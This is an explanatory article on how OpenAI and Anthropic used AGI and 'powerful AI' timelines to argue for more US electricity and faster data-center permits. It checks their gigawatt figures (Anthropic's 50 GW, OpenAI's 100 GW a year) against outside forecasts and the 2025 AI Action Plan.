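# How OpenAI and Anthropic used AGI timelines to argue for US power and data centers, and what the federal government adopted

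## The companies, the agencies and the terms of the debate

In 2025 two American artificial intelligence (AI) companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, told the US government that AI able to match people at most intellectual work was close. They argued that the country would need far more electricity, and much faster permits, to build that AI at home and keep its lead over China. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes a competing assistant, Claude. Both companies made these arguments in letters to federal agencies and in policy papers. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a national strategy, the AI Action Plan, and President Trump signed an order on permits for data centers, the large buildings full of specialized chips where companies make and run AI models.

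The companies argue that very capable AI will exist by a certain date and that making it will take a certain number of gigawatts. Because power plants and transmission lines take years to build, they say, approvals have to come well before that date, and the government should use certain legal tools to speed them up. But an official who simply likes building power plants could speed up permits without adopting anyone's gigawatt target or having any opinion about AGI. So the claim that Washington listened to the AI companies could mean that it adopted their remedies, their numbers, or their reasons, and each of those needs its own evidence.

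Both companies also wanted the power for themselves. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center construction program. By October, according to Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, the program had six sites and nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. Anthropic expected to need data centers of several gigawatts for its own models before the end of the decade. Both companies would therefore gain from faster permits even if AGI were twenty years off, though that doesn't make their forecasts wrong.

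### AGI and powerful AI

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it. Lehane (2025), in OpenAI's March submission to the White House, described an American AI sector that "approaches" AGI and a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake that sector by 2030. The 2030 date is China's target, not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

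Anthropic instead uses the term "powerful AI", which it described in a submission one week before OpenAI's (Anthropic, 2025). Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and be able to use every interface available to a person working at a computer. It could also reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and operate laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic compared this to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought the first such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

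The two terms overlap but differ. Some people might consider a model AGI if it outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks, even if it loses track of a task after an afternoon's work, though it would not be powerful AI in Anthropic's sense.

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when either kind of system will exist. Anthropic's timeline gives a date and describes the system, so by 2028 people can judge roughly whether it held. They can judge only roughly because there is also no test for being as good as a Nobel Prize winner. A forecast that says only "approaches" is much harder to prove wrong.

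### From intelligence to electricity

Both companies hold that AI models improve predictably as developers put more computation into them. Because computation requires electricity, they use their forecasts of AI progress to argue for more power plants.

Developers use the computation for training and inference. In training, they produce a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and letting it learn the patterns. Inference is running the finished model for users. *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic's policy paper on power supply, explains that developers train the largest models mostly inside single data centers, where physical links join the chips into one huge cluster. Training therefore needs a great deal of electricity in a few places. Answering one user takes very little computation by comparison, but OpenAI alone had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and users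 want quick answers. Anthropic expects inference to spread over many smaller data centers close to customers.

The distinction between training and inference matters because the timeline argument is mostly about training, which is supposed to produce powerful AI by a given date. Demand for inference depends on how many people want to use AI, and it could keep growing for years even if the models stopped improving. Anthropic reports that many people expect inference to use at least as much energy as training. If so, half or more of the demand may not depend on the AGI date. However, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had also found ways to make models more intelligent by using more computation at the moment of use, so some inference also increases capability.

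### What a data center needs

In May 2025, when the Department of Energy was considering whether to offer federal land for data centers, OpenAI described the kind of site it needed. Chan Park (2025), the company's head of US and Canada policy, asked for at least 300 buildable acres on stable ground, with industrial quantities of water for cooling, roads and rail for heavy equipment, and electricians and builders nearby. OpenAI gave priority to power that would be available soon over new kinds of nuclear and geothermal plants, which could come later.

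That power can come from the grid, if the local utility has capacity to spare, or from a plant next to the data center. Engineers call on-site power "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Joining the grid requires interconnection, which is the study, approval and construction needed to connect a large user or a power plant safely. Anthropic says interconnection usually takes four to six years for a power plant. An on-site plant can get a data center running at partial capacity sooner, but states generally require separate approvals for it.

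Each part can delay the others. A finished data center can't operate without a power connection, and a distant new power plant can't supply it until someone builds the transmission line. Anthropic adds that nearly all the approvals, except interconnection, must come before construction can begin.

### Gigawatts, and what they leave out

A watt measures the rate at which electricity is supplied, like liters per minute from a tap, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. OpenAI's infrastructure paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) equates one gigawatt with roughly the needs of a small American city.

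To get an amount of energy, multiply the rate by the time. A data center that draws 1 GW in every hour of the year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or about 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh).

The United States uses somewhat more than 4,000 TWh a year, so this one site would take about 0.2% of the total. Fifty such sites would draw 50 GW, Anthropic's figure for what the American AI sector needs, and would use about 438 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of the total. These are upper limits, because data centers do not run at full power all year.

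Power plants also run below full output, and by a much larger margin. A plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce at one moment. OpenAI puts the total for existing US plants at 1,251 GW. If they all ran at full output all year, they would produce nearly 11,000 TWh, more than two and a half times what the country uses. But operators keep some plants in reserve for the hottest afternoons, and solar panels produce nothing at night. An American solar farm averages about a quarter of its nameplate capacity, so matching the yearly consumption of a data center that draws a steady 1 GW takes about 4 GW of panels, plus storage.

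The companies' headline power figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's 50 GW is power dedicated to AI. The 100 GW a year that OpenAI requested in October 2025 is new capacity for the entire country, including replacements for plants that retire.

### Who decides

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) collected the companies' comments on the AI Action Plan. The office advises the president and helps write strategy, but it does not issue building permits or connect anyone to the grid.

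The Department of Energy can do more. It could lease land it controls to developers, it can lend money for energy projects, and it has some powers to take part in building transmission lines. It can also press the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to act, as it did in October 2025 over the connection of very large electricity users. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, but Anthropic says it mostly sets the limits within which utilities and regional grid operators write their own interconnection rules, which vary by district. The utilities then study and approve each connection.

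State and local governments control zoning and many environmental permits, and state utility commissions must approve new transmission lines. Anthropic singled out state and local zoning as especially onerous. Federal land comes up repeatedly in the companies' papers because developers who build there can avoid this zoning. But using federal land brings in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires environmental reviews of federal decisions, and these reviews can take years.

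The office that received the forecasts controls hardly any of the steps they were meant to speed up. Anthropic argued that the executive branch as a whole could speed up those steps without new powers from Congress.

### How the government asked for advice

A request for information (RFI) is a federal agency's public call for comments before it decides on a policy. Anyone may answer, and the agency does not have to follow any of the answers.

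The RFI for the AI Action Plan appeared on 6 February 2025 as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, issued it on OSTP's behalf. President Trump had ordered the plan two weeks earlier and put his science adviser, his AI and crypto "czar" and the national security adviser in charge of it. Responses were due by 15 March and limited to 15 pages. They could address any AI policy, and the suggested topics included data centers and energy consumption. The government promised only to take the comments "into consideration". In April the White House (2025) announced that more than 10,000 of them had been published. NITRD counts 10,068, excluding duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

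Each respondent also had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the text without attribution, which makes influence harder to trace. Just Security, a law and policy site, found calls for infrastructure and energy reform in the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Center for a New American Security (a think tank) and the Business Roundtable (an association of chief executives). After the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's own submission. That may be true, but when this many organizations ask for faster permits, the plan's support for faster permits is very weak evidence of who persuaded whom. A distinctive number or an AGI date in a federal document would be much better evidence.

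In September, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published another request, *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with comments due on 27 October. It asked which federal rules hold AI back. OSTP said it would not reply to individual submissions and that a response would not oblige anyone to pursue the ideas in it. The notice gives examples of rules written with human doctors and drivers in mind, and does not mention electricity or data centers. OpenAI still asked for a national power target in response, Axios (2025) reported on the day of the deadline.

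The Department of Energy also asked for comments about federal land, and Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, asked for comments for a House working group on AI and energy. The companies published policy papers on their own initiative as well.

### The documents by date

- 13 November 2024: OpenAI (2024) publishes its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*.
- 13 January 2025: OpenAI (2025) releases its *Economic Blueprint*, to which it adds workforce proposals on 20 February.
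- 6 March 2025: Anthropic sends OSTP its submission on the AI Action Plan.
- 13 March 2025: Lehane sends OSTP the submission from OpenAI.
- 7 May 2025: Park replies for OpenAI to the Department of Energy's questions about federal land.
- June 2025: OpenAI's comments to the House working group become public in Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025).
- 21 July 2025: Anthropic issues its policy paper on power supply, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025).
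- 23 July 2025: the White House publishes the AI Action Plan; President Trump's data-center permitting order dates from the same month.
- September 2025: OpenAI publishes *Electrons Are Destiny*, its second infrastructure blueprint.
- 27 October 2025: Lehane writes to OSTP for OpenAI, with the request for 100 GW a year.
- 18 December 2025: OpenAI writes to OSTP about AI in scientific research, in a letter by Park (2025), *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*.
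- February 2026: Anthropic pledges to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause, as TechBriefly (2026) reported on the 12th.

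## Anthropic's argument from powerful AI to 50 gigawatts

In its submission of 6 March 2025 on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) told the White House that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration" and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. In July it published *Build AI in America*, which also gives a figure of 50 gigawatts, but for 2028. The July figure measures a different quantity, and Anthropic derived it differently.

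### The forecast of powerful AI

Under Anthropic's definition, a system is powerful AI only if it has Nobel-level ability, can make full use of a computer, can work independently for long periods and can control physical equipment. A program that proves hard theorems but needs a person to restart it every hour would not qualify, nor would one that works all week at the level of a good intern.

All four properties describe what the system can do, not its size, the computation that goes into it or the electricity it uses.

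In its submission, Anthropic wrote that the first such systems could arrive "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the accompanying blog post, it wrote that it expects them in late 2026 or early 2027. Neither text gives a probability, but the post makes the stronger forecast. "As soon as" gives the earliest plausible date, and someone who saw a one in ten chance of powerful AI by 2027 could honestly write it. "We expect" means that the systems will probably arrive within those few months. Someone who read only the post would come away much more confident than the submission warrants.

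The post gives little evidence for its timeline. Anthropic cited two of its own new products, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming tool Claude Code, and systems from other developers, as signs of growing ability and autonomy. These are evidence of fast progress, but they don't explain why AI should reach Nobel level in 2027 rather than 2031. The government limited submissions to 15 pages, but that limit didn't apply to the blog post, where Anthropic could have given a fuller argument.

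### Five gigawatts for one model

Anthropic began the energy passage of its submission with a separate forecast that by 2027, training a single frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would take networked clusters of chips drawing about 5 GW. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly drew about 30 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) during training, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Anthropic was therefore forecasting that a training run would draw more than 150 times as much power four years after GPT-4's release.

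Anthropic forecast both powerful AI and 5 GW training runs for 2027, but it did not argue that powerful AI requires 5 GW, and its passage on energy doesn't use the term "powerful AI". The 5 GW is an estimate of what the largest training runs will draw if developers keep scaling up. The general belief that more computation makes better models connects the two forecasts. If that's right, whoever first builds powerful AI will probably do it on one of the largest clusters of the day. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how much computation Nobel-level AI takes. Anthropic could have expected powerful AI in 2035 and still forecast 5 GW for 2027, and an official could accept either forecast while rejecting the other.

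### The March target and the threat of moving abroad

Anthropic then applied the 5 GW figure to "all leading AI developers" and concluded that the country would need tens of additional gigawatts within three years, or by early 2028, plus substantial power for inference. It asked the government to "consider" a target of 50 additional GW by 2027.

Anthropic didn't show how it got from "tens" to 50. Ten developers training on 5 GW each would need 50 GW, and so would five developers each using 5 GW for training and another 5 GW for inference. "By 2027" is also ambiguous. It could mean before the year begins, which left about 22 months, or before it ends, which left about 34.

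Anthropic said in July that 20 to 25 GW is roughly twice New York City's peak demand, so the 50 GW it requested would be four to five times that peak. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, understated the request by describing 50 GW as enough to run a large city.

In its submission, Anthropic argued that the federal government should help companies get electricity because developers short of power might move their operations overseas, or postpone important research until there was enough capacity at home. It warned that some authoritarian governments were already trying to attract American AI companies with cheap and abundant energy. If developers trained models or stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in those countries, a foreign power could steal them or cut off access to them.

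The threat of relocation is more serious for training than for inference. IFP notes that developers can put training sites anywhere with enough land, power, chips and expertise, while inference benefits from being close to customers. It lists several foreign projects from 2024, including a proposed campus of about 5 GW in Brazil and a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. But the same Anthropic submission asked for tighter controls on chips sent abroad, and a government that controls the chips can stop much of the relocation. A power shortage would then mostly delay American developers, which is bad for them but much better than handing their models to a rival.

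### The July arithmetic

In July the company explained its calculation. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for one training run in 2027 and a 5 GW data center for one run in 2028. It expected a "handful" of American companies to need similar capacity, for a total of 20 to 25 GW for training. Anthropic didn't specify the number of companies, but the total implies four or five at 5 GW each.

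The last step is clearest in the blog post that introduced the report. There Anthropic wrote that inference would likely need at least as much power as training and that, "put another way", the American AI sector needs at least 50 GW by 2028. Written out, the sum is:

- Four developers × 5 GW = 20 GW for training.
- Five developers × 5 GW = 25 GW for training.
- Training plus an equal amount for inference = 40 to 50 GW.

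So the figure that Anthropic called a minimum is the top of this range. Its assumptions support "at least 40".

The 50 GW figure can be defended as a minimum if inference takes 60% of the total. IFP, which Anthropic cites on inference's share, reports that percentage for Google's AI computing in 2019, 2020 and 2021. At 60%, 20 to 25 GW of training implies a total of 50 to 62.5 GW. But Anthropic didn't make this argument, and the Google figures predate ChatGPT. The total also leaves out experiments, smaller models and developers outside the leading group, all of which would raise it. The missing 10 GW is significant, since it equals two of the giant data centers, but the size of the training run matters much more.

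IFP also gives a reason to expect training and inference to keep using roughly equal amounts of computation. Developers can often use more computation in training to get a model that needs less to run. Suppose a model will use 1 unit of computation in training and 99 in inference over its life. If the developer uses ten times as much in training, inference can fall by up to a factor of ten, bringing the total down from 100 units to as little as 10 + 9.9 = 19.9. As long as one side is much larger than the other, developers can save money by shifting computation toward the smaller one.

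Anthropic's 5 GW forecast is also conditional, which the headline figure doesn't show. In the July report, the sentence giving the forecast begins "If the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential", so it assumes that the government adopts something like the remedy the company was asking for. Without that remedy, Anthropic would presumably train on a smaller data center, or somewhere else. The 50 GW is needed only to meet a particular goal, which Anthropic described as keeping American leadership in AI.

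### The outside forecasts

Earlier in the July report, before discussing training runs, Anthropic also derived the 50 GW figure from outside forecasts. It listed several for 2028 and concluded that the US must be ready to operate at least 50 GW for AI. It introduced the three main forecasts as examples "from this year", although only one dates from 2025.

The oldest forecast comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers. Anthropic says that *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) predicted AI would need about 80 GW worldwide by 2028, including 56 GW in the United States. According to IFP, SemiAnalysis combined construction forecasts for more than 3,500 North American data centers with estimates of how much power new AI chips would draw. The 56 GW covers only servers and networking equipment. IFP adds 30% for cooling and other overheads,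 which would bring the US figure to about 73 GW.

*How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), from the research institute RAND, uses the supply of chips to project that AI data centers worldwide will need 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. Anthropic took a figure of 117 GW for 2028 from the underlying study. All three figures assume that chip production keeps growing exponentially. Anthropic noted that the United States accounts for almost half of the power that data centers use worldwide; half of 117 GW is 58.5 GW.

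Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, forecast 74 to 132 GW for all American data centers, including those not used for AI. Anthropic wrote that the data centers "will operate using" this much, which is misleading. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, gives the laboratory's forecast as 325 to 580 TWh of energy a year by 2028. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 37 to 66 GW, so the 74 to 132 GW is capacity, and the data centers would use only about half of it on average.

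| Forecast for 2028 | Gigawatts | Area | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 56 | United States | AI servers and networking, without cooling |
| RAND | 117 | World | AI data centers, if chip supply keeps growing exponentially |
| Lawrence Berkeley | 74–132 | United States | Capacity of all data centers, with or without AI |
| Anthropic | At least 50 | United States | Total capacity for AI |

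Anthropic's figure of 50 GW looks moderate beside these three, but the company chose which forecasts to include. The only low forecast in its report is one from 2023, of 14 to 19 GW worldwide, which it treated as out of date. It left out Goldman Sachs, although two sources in its footnotes discuss the bank's estimates. IFP reports that Goldman Sachs expected AI's power demand to grow by about 20 GW worldwide between 2024 and 2030. *Powering AI data centers* (2024), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, cites the bank's estimate that all American data centers would require 47 GW of new generating capacity through 2030. Both figures imply that 50 GW for American AI by 2028 is too high, the first by a wide margin. Anthropic may have thought the bank's estimates, made in spring 2024, were out of date, but it included the SemiAnalysis forecast, which is older.

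Anthropic went from global forecasts to an American requirement by also assuming that the United States has to keep pace with worldwide growth to stay at the frontier. But a country could stay at the frontier by training all the best models, even if customers elsewhere ran them in their own data centers. It might lose business and some influence, and perhaps that's reason enough to build.

Anthropic reached its 50 GW figure without assuming powerful AI, using extrapolations by RAND and SemiAnalysis. RAND extrapolated from chip production and SemiAnalysis from data-center construction, so even someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away can use both.

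### What changed in four months

| | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier training run in 2027 | About 5 GW | 2 GW |
| One frontier training run in 2028 | No figure | 5 GW |
| What the 50 GW measures | Additional power dedicated to AI | Total capacity required for AI |
| Date for the 50 GW | 2027 | 2028 |
| Arrival of powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 | No date |

The delay is the biggest change in the numbers. Under the July method, four or five developers with 2 GW each would use 8 to 10 GW for training in 2027. An equal amount for inference would bring the total to 16 to 20 GW. In March, Anthropic had asked for 50 additional GW by that year.

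Anthropic did not explain the revision in the July report. The reason may be its construction schedule, which allowed up to two years to build a large data center after approval. On that schedule, a 5 GW training run in 2027 required fully permitted sites by the end of 2025.

The move from 50 "additional" gigawatts to 50 in total looks like a small retreat, of about 5 GW. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports an estimate of around 5 GW for all American AI capacity in 2025, so reaching a total of 50 would require about 45 more.

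The wording also differs. In March the company wanted the country to "build" 50 GW of power, whereas capacity to serve data centers can come partly from existing plants with some to spare. Readers soon missed this distinction. King & Spalding, a law firm, wrote that a leading AI lab (apparently Anthropic) projected a need for 50 GW of new generating capacity by 2028, which combines the July date with something like the March definition.

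Anthropic's July report did not say when the company expected powerful AI, or repeat the four-part definition from March. It mentioned 2028 in connection with electricity, as the year when the company expected infrastructure shortages to start seriously limiting AI work in the United States. The report did not withdraw or contradict the earlier date for powerful AI. But an official who read only that report could adopt every number in it without coming across the idea of a country of geniuses in a data center.

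Much of the urgency in Anthropic's argument came from competition with China. Anthropic wrote that China had brought more than 400 GW of generating capacity online in the previous year and the United States about a tenth as much, not counting storage. The 400 GW is nameplate capacity for the whole Chinese economy. Anthropic took it from a paper on record additions of solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their nameplate capacity. The figure is good evidence that China can build power plants very fast, but it doesn't show how much of the electricity goes to AI.

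### Where the 5 GW comes from

The July sum depends heavily on the 5 GW training run. Anthropic wrote that leading AI developers and other experts expected a single state-of-the-art model to require a 5 GW data center by 2028–2030, and that this matched its own projections. It cited one source for each group.

For developers' expectations, Anthropic cited a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. In its one sentence on the subject, DLA Piper wrote that leading AI companies anticipate data centers of as much as 5 GW, without giving a year or mentioning training. Anthropic acknowledged in its footnote that the briefing characterizes the companies' expectations. But Anthropic is a leading AI company, so a law firm's summary of what such companies expect hardly counts as outside confirmation of what Anthropic expects.

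The expert source, IFP, is better evidence, though relying on it is also partly circular. IFP's own figure is 5 GW by 2030, two years later than Anthropic's date. IFP mentions 2028 as the earliest date for a supercomputer of up to 5 GW that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning, so the earlier date again comes from AI companies' plans.

IFP also makes a separate argument from the growth of computation, which it estimates at about fivefold a year for the largest models. Developers can avoid some of the need for bigger clusters by training for longer. GPT-3's training took 15 days and GPT-4's took 95. Past about 14 months, though, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and software. Training for 14 months would cut the required cluster by a factor of 4.4 compared with GPT-4, and using the chips perfectly, which nobody can do, would cut it by another 2.5. Together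 these give a factor of 11, which fivefold annual growth would use up in about 18 months, and then the clusters would have to get bigger. This part of the case isn't circular, but it supports a date of 2030.

Other forecasts based on trends were also well below 5 GW for 2028. RAND expected training to demand up to 1 GW in a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. Anthropic's report used RAND's estimate of total demand but left out its training estimate for 2028, which is a fifth of Anthropic's. *Scaling Intelligence*, published by the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, and the research group Epoch AI, came out in August 2025, too late for Anthropic to cite. According to S&P Global, it forecasts that the largest training runs will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. PYMNTS's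 *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an April 2025 extrapolation that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW in June 2030, which implies a little over 2 GW in mid-2028 if power doubles every year.

The method behind such forecasts is simple. Epoch AI starts from the growth in training computation, four to five times a year, and divides it by the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of chips and by the yearly growth in the length of training runs:

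growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

The power drawn by the largest training runs has historically grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year. The largest runs in 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW, so three more years at that rate would bring them to between 1.1 and 1.6 GW in 2028. Reaching 5 GW that year would take growth by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7 a year. That would be a clear break with the trend, though not an absurd one for an industry with so much new money. The largest single sites have since grown at closer to the old rate, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

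With training runs of 1 to 2 GW each, four or five developers need 4 to 10 GW for training, and an equal amount for inference brings the total to 8 to 20 GW. The country might still need 50 GW for AI by 2028, as RAND's total implies, but most of it would then go to inference, experiments and other companies rather than to a handful of giant training runs.

The best defense of the 5 GW figure is that Anthropic knew its own plans, and a company's plan to train on 5 GW in 2028 is better evidence of its demand than an outsider's trend line. But that defense covers only Anthropic's own demand. The total multiplies the figure by four or five to include its rivals, and Anthropic gave no evidence that each of them would reach the same size in the same year.

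### Power that arrives after powerful AI

In March, Anthropic's dates were consistent, because powerful AI might come in 2027 and a 5 GW training run that year might produce it. In July, Anthropic moved the 5 GW run to 2028, after the date when it had expected powerful AI to exist.

If the March forecast is right, the July projections imply that a developer will train the first powerful AI on at most 2 GW. If that AI arrives in late 2026, the figure will probably be much lower, because training has to finish first. Work on the data center would have had to start before any reform proposed in July 2025 could speed it up. The power added in 2028 would come too late for the first powerful AI, so the case for that power has to rest on training later models and running all of them.

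Anthropic didn't address this in either document, but there is a good reply. A "country" of Nobel-level geniuses means running an enormous number of copies of a model at once, and every copy needs chips and electricity. Powerful AI would therefore increase the demand for power, and a nation that had the model without enough electricity would get little work out of it. Anthropic made part of this argument in its March submission when it wrote that running AI throughout business, government and society would take substantial power.

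The developer of a powerful model would keep its lead only by training better ones, because competitors with much less electricity would soon catch up. IFP estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If training a powerful model takes a 2 GW data center in 2027, training an equally capable one in the same time would take about 0.7 GW in 2028 and about 0.2 GW in 2029. Anthropic also wrote in March that it anticipated dramatic advances over the next two to four years, a period that extends to 2029.

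The phrase "as soon as" also allows for delay. If powerful AI takes until 2029, power that comes online in 2028 is just in time to train it. The case for giant training sites is therefore stronger if powerful AI comes a year or two late, which is odd because the argument's urgency comes from an early date.

The most convincing of these replies is that using AI will take power, but it supports building a different kind of data center. Inference can run in many smaller data centers near customers and doesn't need 5 GW in one place. Anthropic's most forceful proposal, using emergency powers to compel grid connections, applied only to the large training sites, which are the hardest part of the plan to justify if powerful AI arrives in 2027.

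Even if the reply succeeds, anyone who expects powerful AI in 2027 has good reason to distrust Anthropic's power forecast for 2028. Anthropic based that forecast on how people were developing AI in 2025. Powerful AI working on chips and algorithms from 2027 might sharply reduce the electricity that a given model needs. It might also make AI so useful that demand goes far beyond 50 GW.

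## OpenAI's argument from AGI and a 2030 race to 100 gigawatts a year

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI didn't give the government a date for powerful AI or a power requirement for specific training runs. OpenAI took its 2030 deadline from a target that China's government set in a 2017 national plan, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the date doesn't depend on any forecast of AGI. OpenAI also changed its power figures several times before October 2025, when it asked for 100 GW of new capacity a year.

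### The 5 GW data center of 2024

On 12 September 2024, the Biden administration hosted AI executives and utility companies at the White House, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attended. Soon afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* (2024), OpenAI gave officials a document on the benefits of building 5 GW data centers in several states, which it presented as necessary for developing more advanced models and competing with China.

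The document was mostly about economics. Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc* reports that one 5 GW data center would cover 30 million square feet and hold about two million GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. It would cost $100 billion and bring in $40 billion a year. About 4,000 people would work there. OpenAI estimated that each site would create or support between 32,000 jobs in West Virginia and 48,000 in Texas, including jobs in the shops and restaurants that serve the workers.

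None of this explains why a better model would need 5 GW. An OpenAI source told Data Center Dynamics that the figure was "illustrative" of the scale that the company and many others thought necessary. At the start of 2024, all of Microsoft's data centers worldwide had a combined capacity of 5 GW. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* that experts doubted anyone could supply that much power.

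OpenAI's national figures varied too. In the analysis behind the pitch, OpenAI (2024) cited the Goldman Sachs estimate of 47 GW by 2030 that Anthropic later left out of its report. On 4 November the company answered questions from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. It wrote in its *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth* that transformative AI models might require 100 GW by 2030, half of all the capacity it expected North America to add. Later that month Lehane told CNBC that the American AI industry would need about 50 GW by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI*. "Might require" allows for a lower number, but an official planning for AI's demand would still have had to choose between two figures that the same company gave in the same month.

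The Biden administration set up a task force on AI data centers after the September meeting. Its last assessment, the White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025), recommended faster permits for data centers to keep the country's competitive lead. OpenAI therefore had official support for faster permits, its main remedy, two months before it mentioned AGI in its submission on the AI Action Plan.

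### The economic blueprint and the waiting money

In its January economic blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), OpenAI called chips, data, energy and talent the keys to winning on AI. It wrote that demand for computation and energy far exceeded supply, but gave no figure in gigawatts. Its case was mostly economic. It argued that building enough data centers, chip factories and power plants would create tens of thousands of skilled jobs and help bring industry back to the United States.

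OpenAI proposed AI Economic Zones, in which local, state and federal governments would work with the industry to speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. In the original version, from November 2024, OpenAI suggested that states subsidizing a project could require the developer to reserve some of its computing power for public universities. The March 2025 version added tax incentives and exemptions from federal environmental review. The zones address a real problem, since no single government controls all the approvals. But OpenAI didn't say who would decide when a state and a federal agency disagreed, which is when a project is most likely to stall.

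In the blueprint, OpenAI argued for urgency by saying that an estimated $175 billion was sitting in global funds awaiting investment in AI projects, and that it would flow to projects backed by China if the United States didn't attract it. Two months earlier, in its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI had described the same $175 billion as uncommitted money in global infrastructure funds, citing an outside estimate made for the company. Infrastructure funds also buy toll roads, ports and pipelines, so the money was not necessarily waiting for AI projects. OpenAI also said in that comment that there was "no third option" besides American and Chinese projects, but a fund could invest in a French data center or a Canadian port.

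The $175 billion is also small for this industry. OpenAI put the price of a 5 GW data center at $100 billion, so the sum wouldn't pay for two of them. OpenAI's Stargate program was nearly three times as large. By March the company was writing of "hundreds of billions" in waiting funds, without giving a source for the increase.

### A sector that "approaches" AGI

In OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025) wrote that the American AI sector was approaching AGI. His main evidence was how quickly computers overtake people on standard tests. This used to take about 20 years after a test was introduced, then took five, and now takes one or two. The trend is good evidence that AI is improving quickly but weaker evidence about AGI, because a program can beat people on one test after another and still be unable to do most office work.

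OpenAI has since set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the submission has no such date. Lehane also did not define what it would mean for China to lead in 2030. China could have the best model, the most users or the most computing power, and each lead would require a different amount of electricity.

A 2030 deadline also favors power plants over transmission lines. In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI estimated that developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, while transmission lines can take ten years or more. A gas plant permitted in 2027 could be running before 2030, but a transmission line begun in 2025 would, at the usual pace, open in 2035. The deadline is therefore a much stronger argument for building plants close to data centers than for the national transmission program that OpenAI also wanted.

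Lehane cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the American lead was narrow. He judged R1 to be at best on par with several American models. But DeepSeek built R1 under American restrictions on chip exports, so its success suggests that having more chips and electricity protects a lead less than OpenAI hoped. OpenAI could answer that DeepSeek would have done better with more computing power, and that extra computing power matters precisely when a lead is narrow. Whether that answer holds depends on how much intelligence a developer gets for each additional gigawatt.

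### Intelligence as a logarithm

Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Altman had made the same claim a month earlier in a blog post, *Three Observations*, where he listed those resources as mainly training compute, data and inference compute.

A logarithm in base 10 is the number of tens you have to multiply together to get a given number. The logarithm of 10 is 1, that of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. The claim can therefore be written as

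intelligence ≈ a + b × log₁₀(resources),

where a and b are constants that depend on how one measures intelligence. Whenever the resources grow tenfold, intelligence rises by the same amount, b.

Suppose a developer adds resources only by running more of the same chips for the same length of time, so its power use grows in proportion to its resources. It starts with a training run that draws 0.1 GW, about as much as the largest runs in 2025.

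| | Power | Additional power for this gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 GW | – |
| First gain | 1 GW | 0.9 GW |
| Second gain | 10 GW | 9 GW |
| Third gain | 100 GW | 90 GW |

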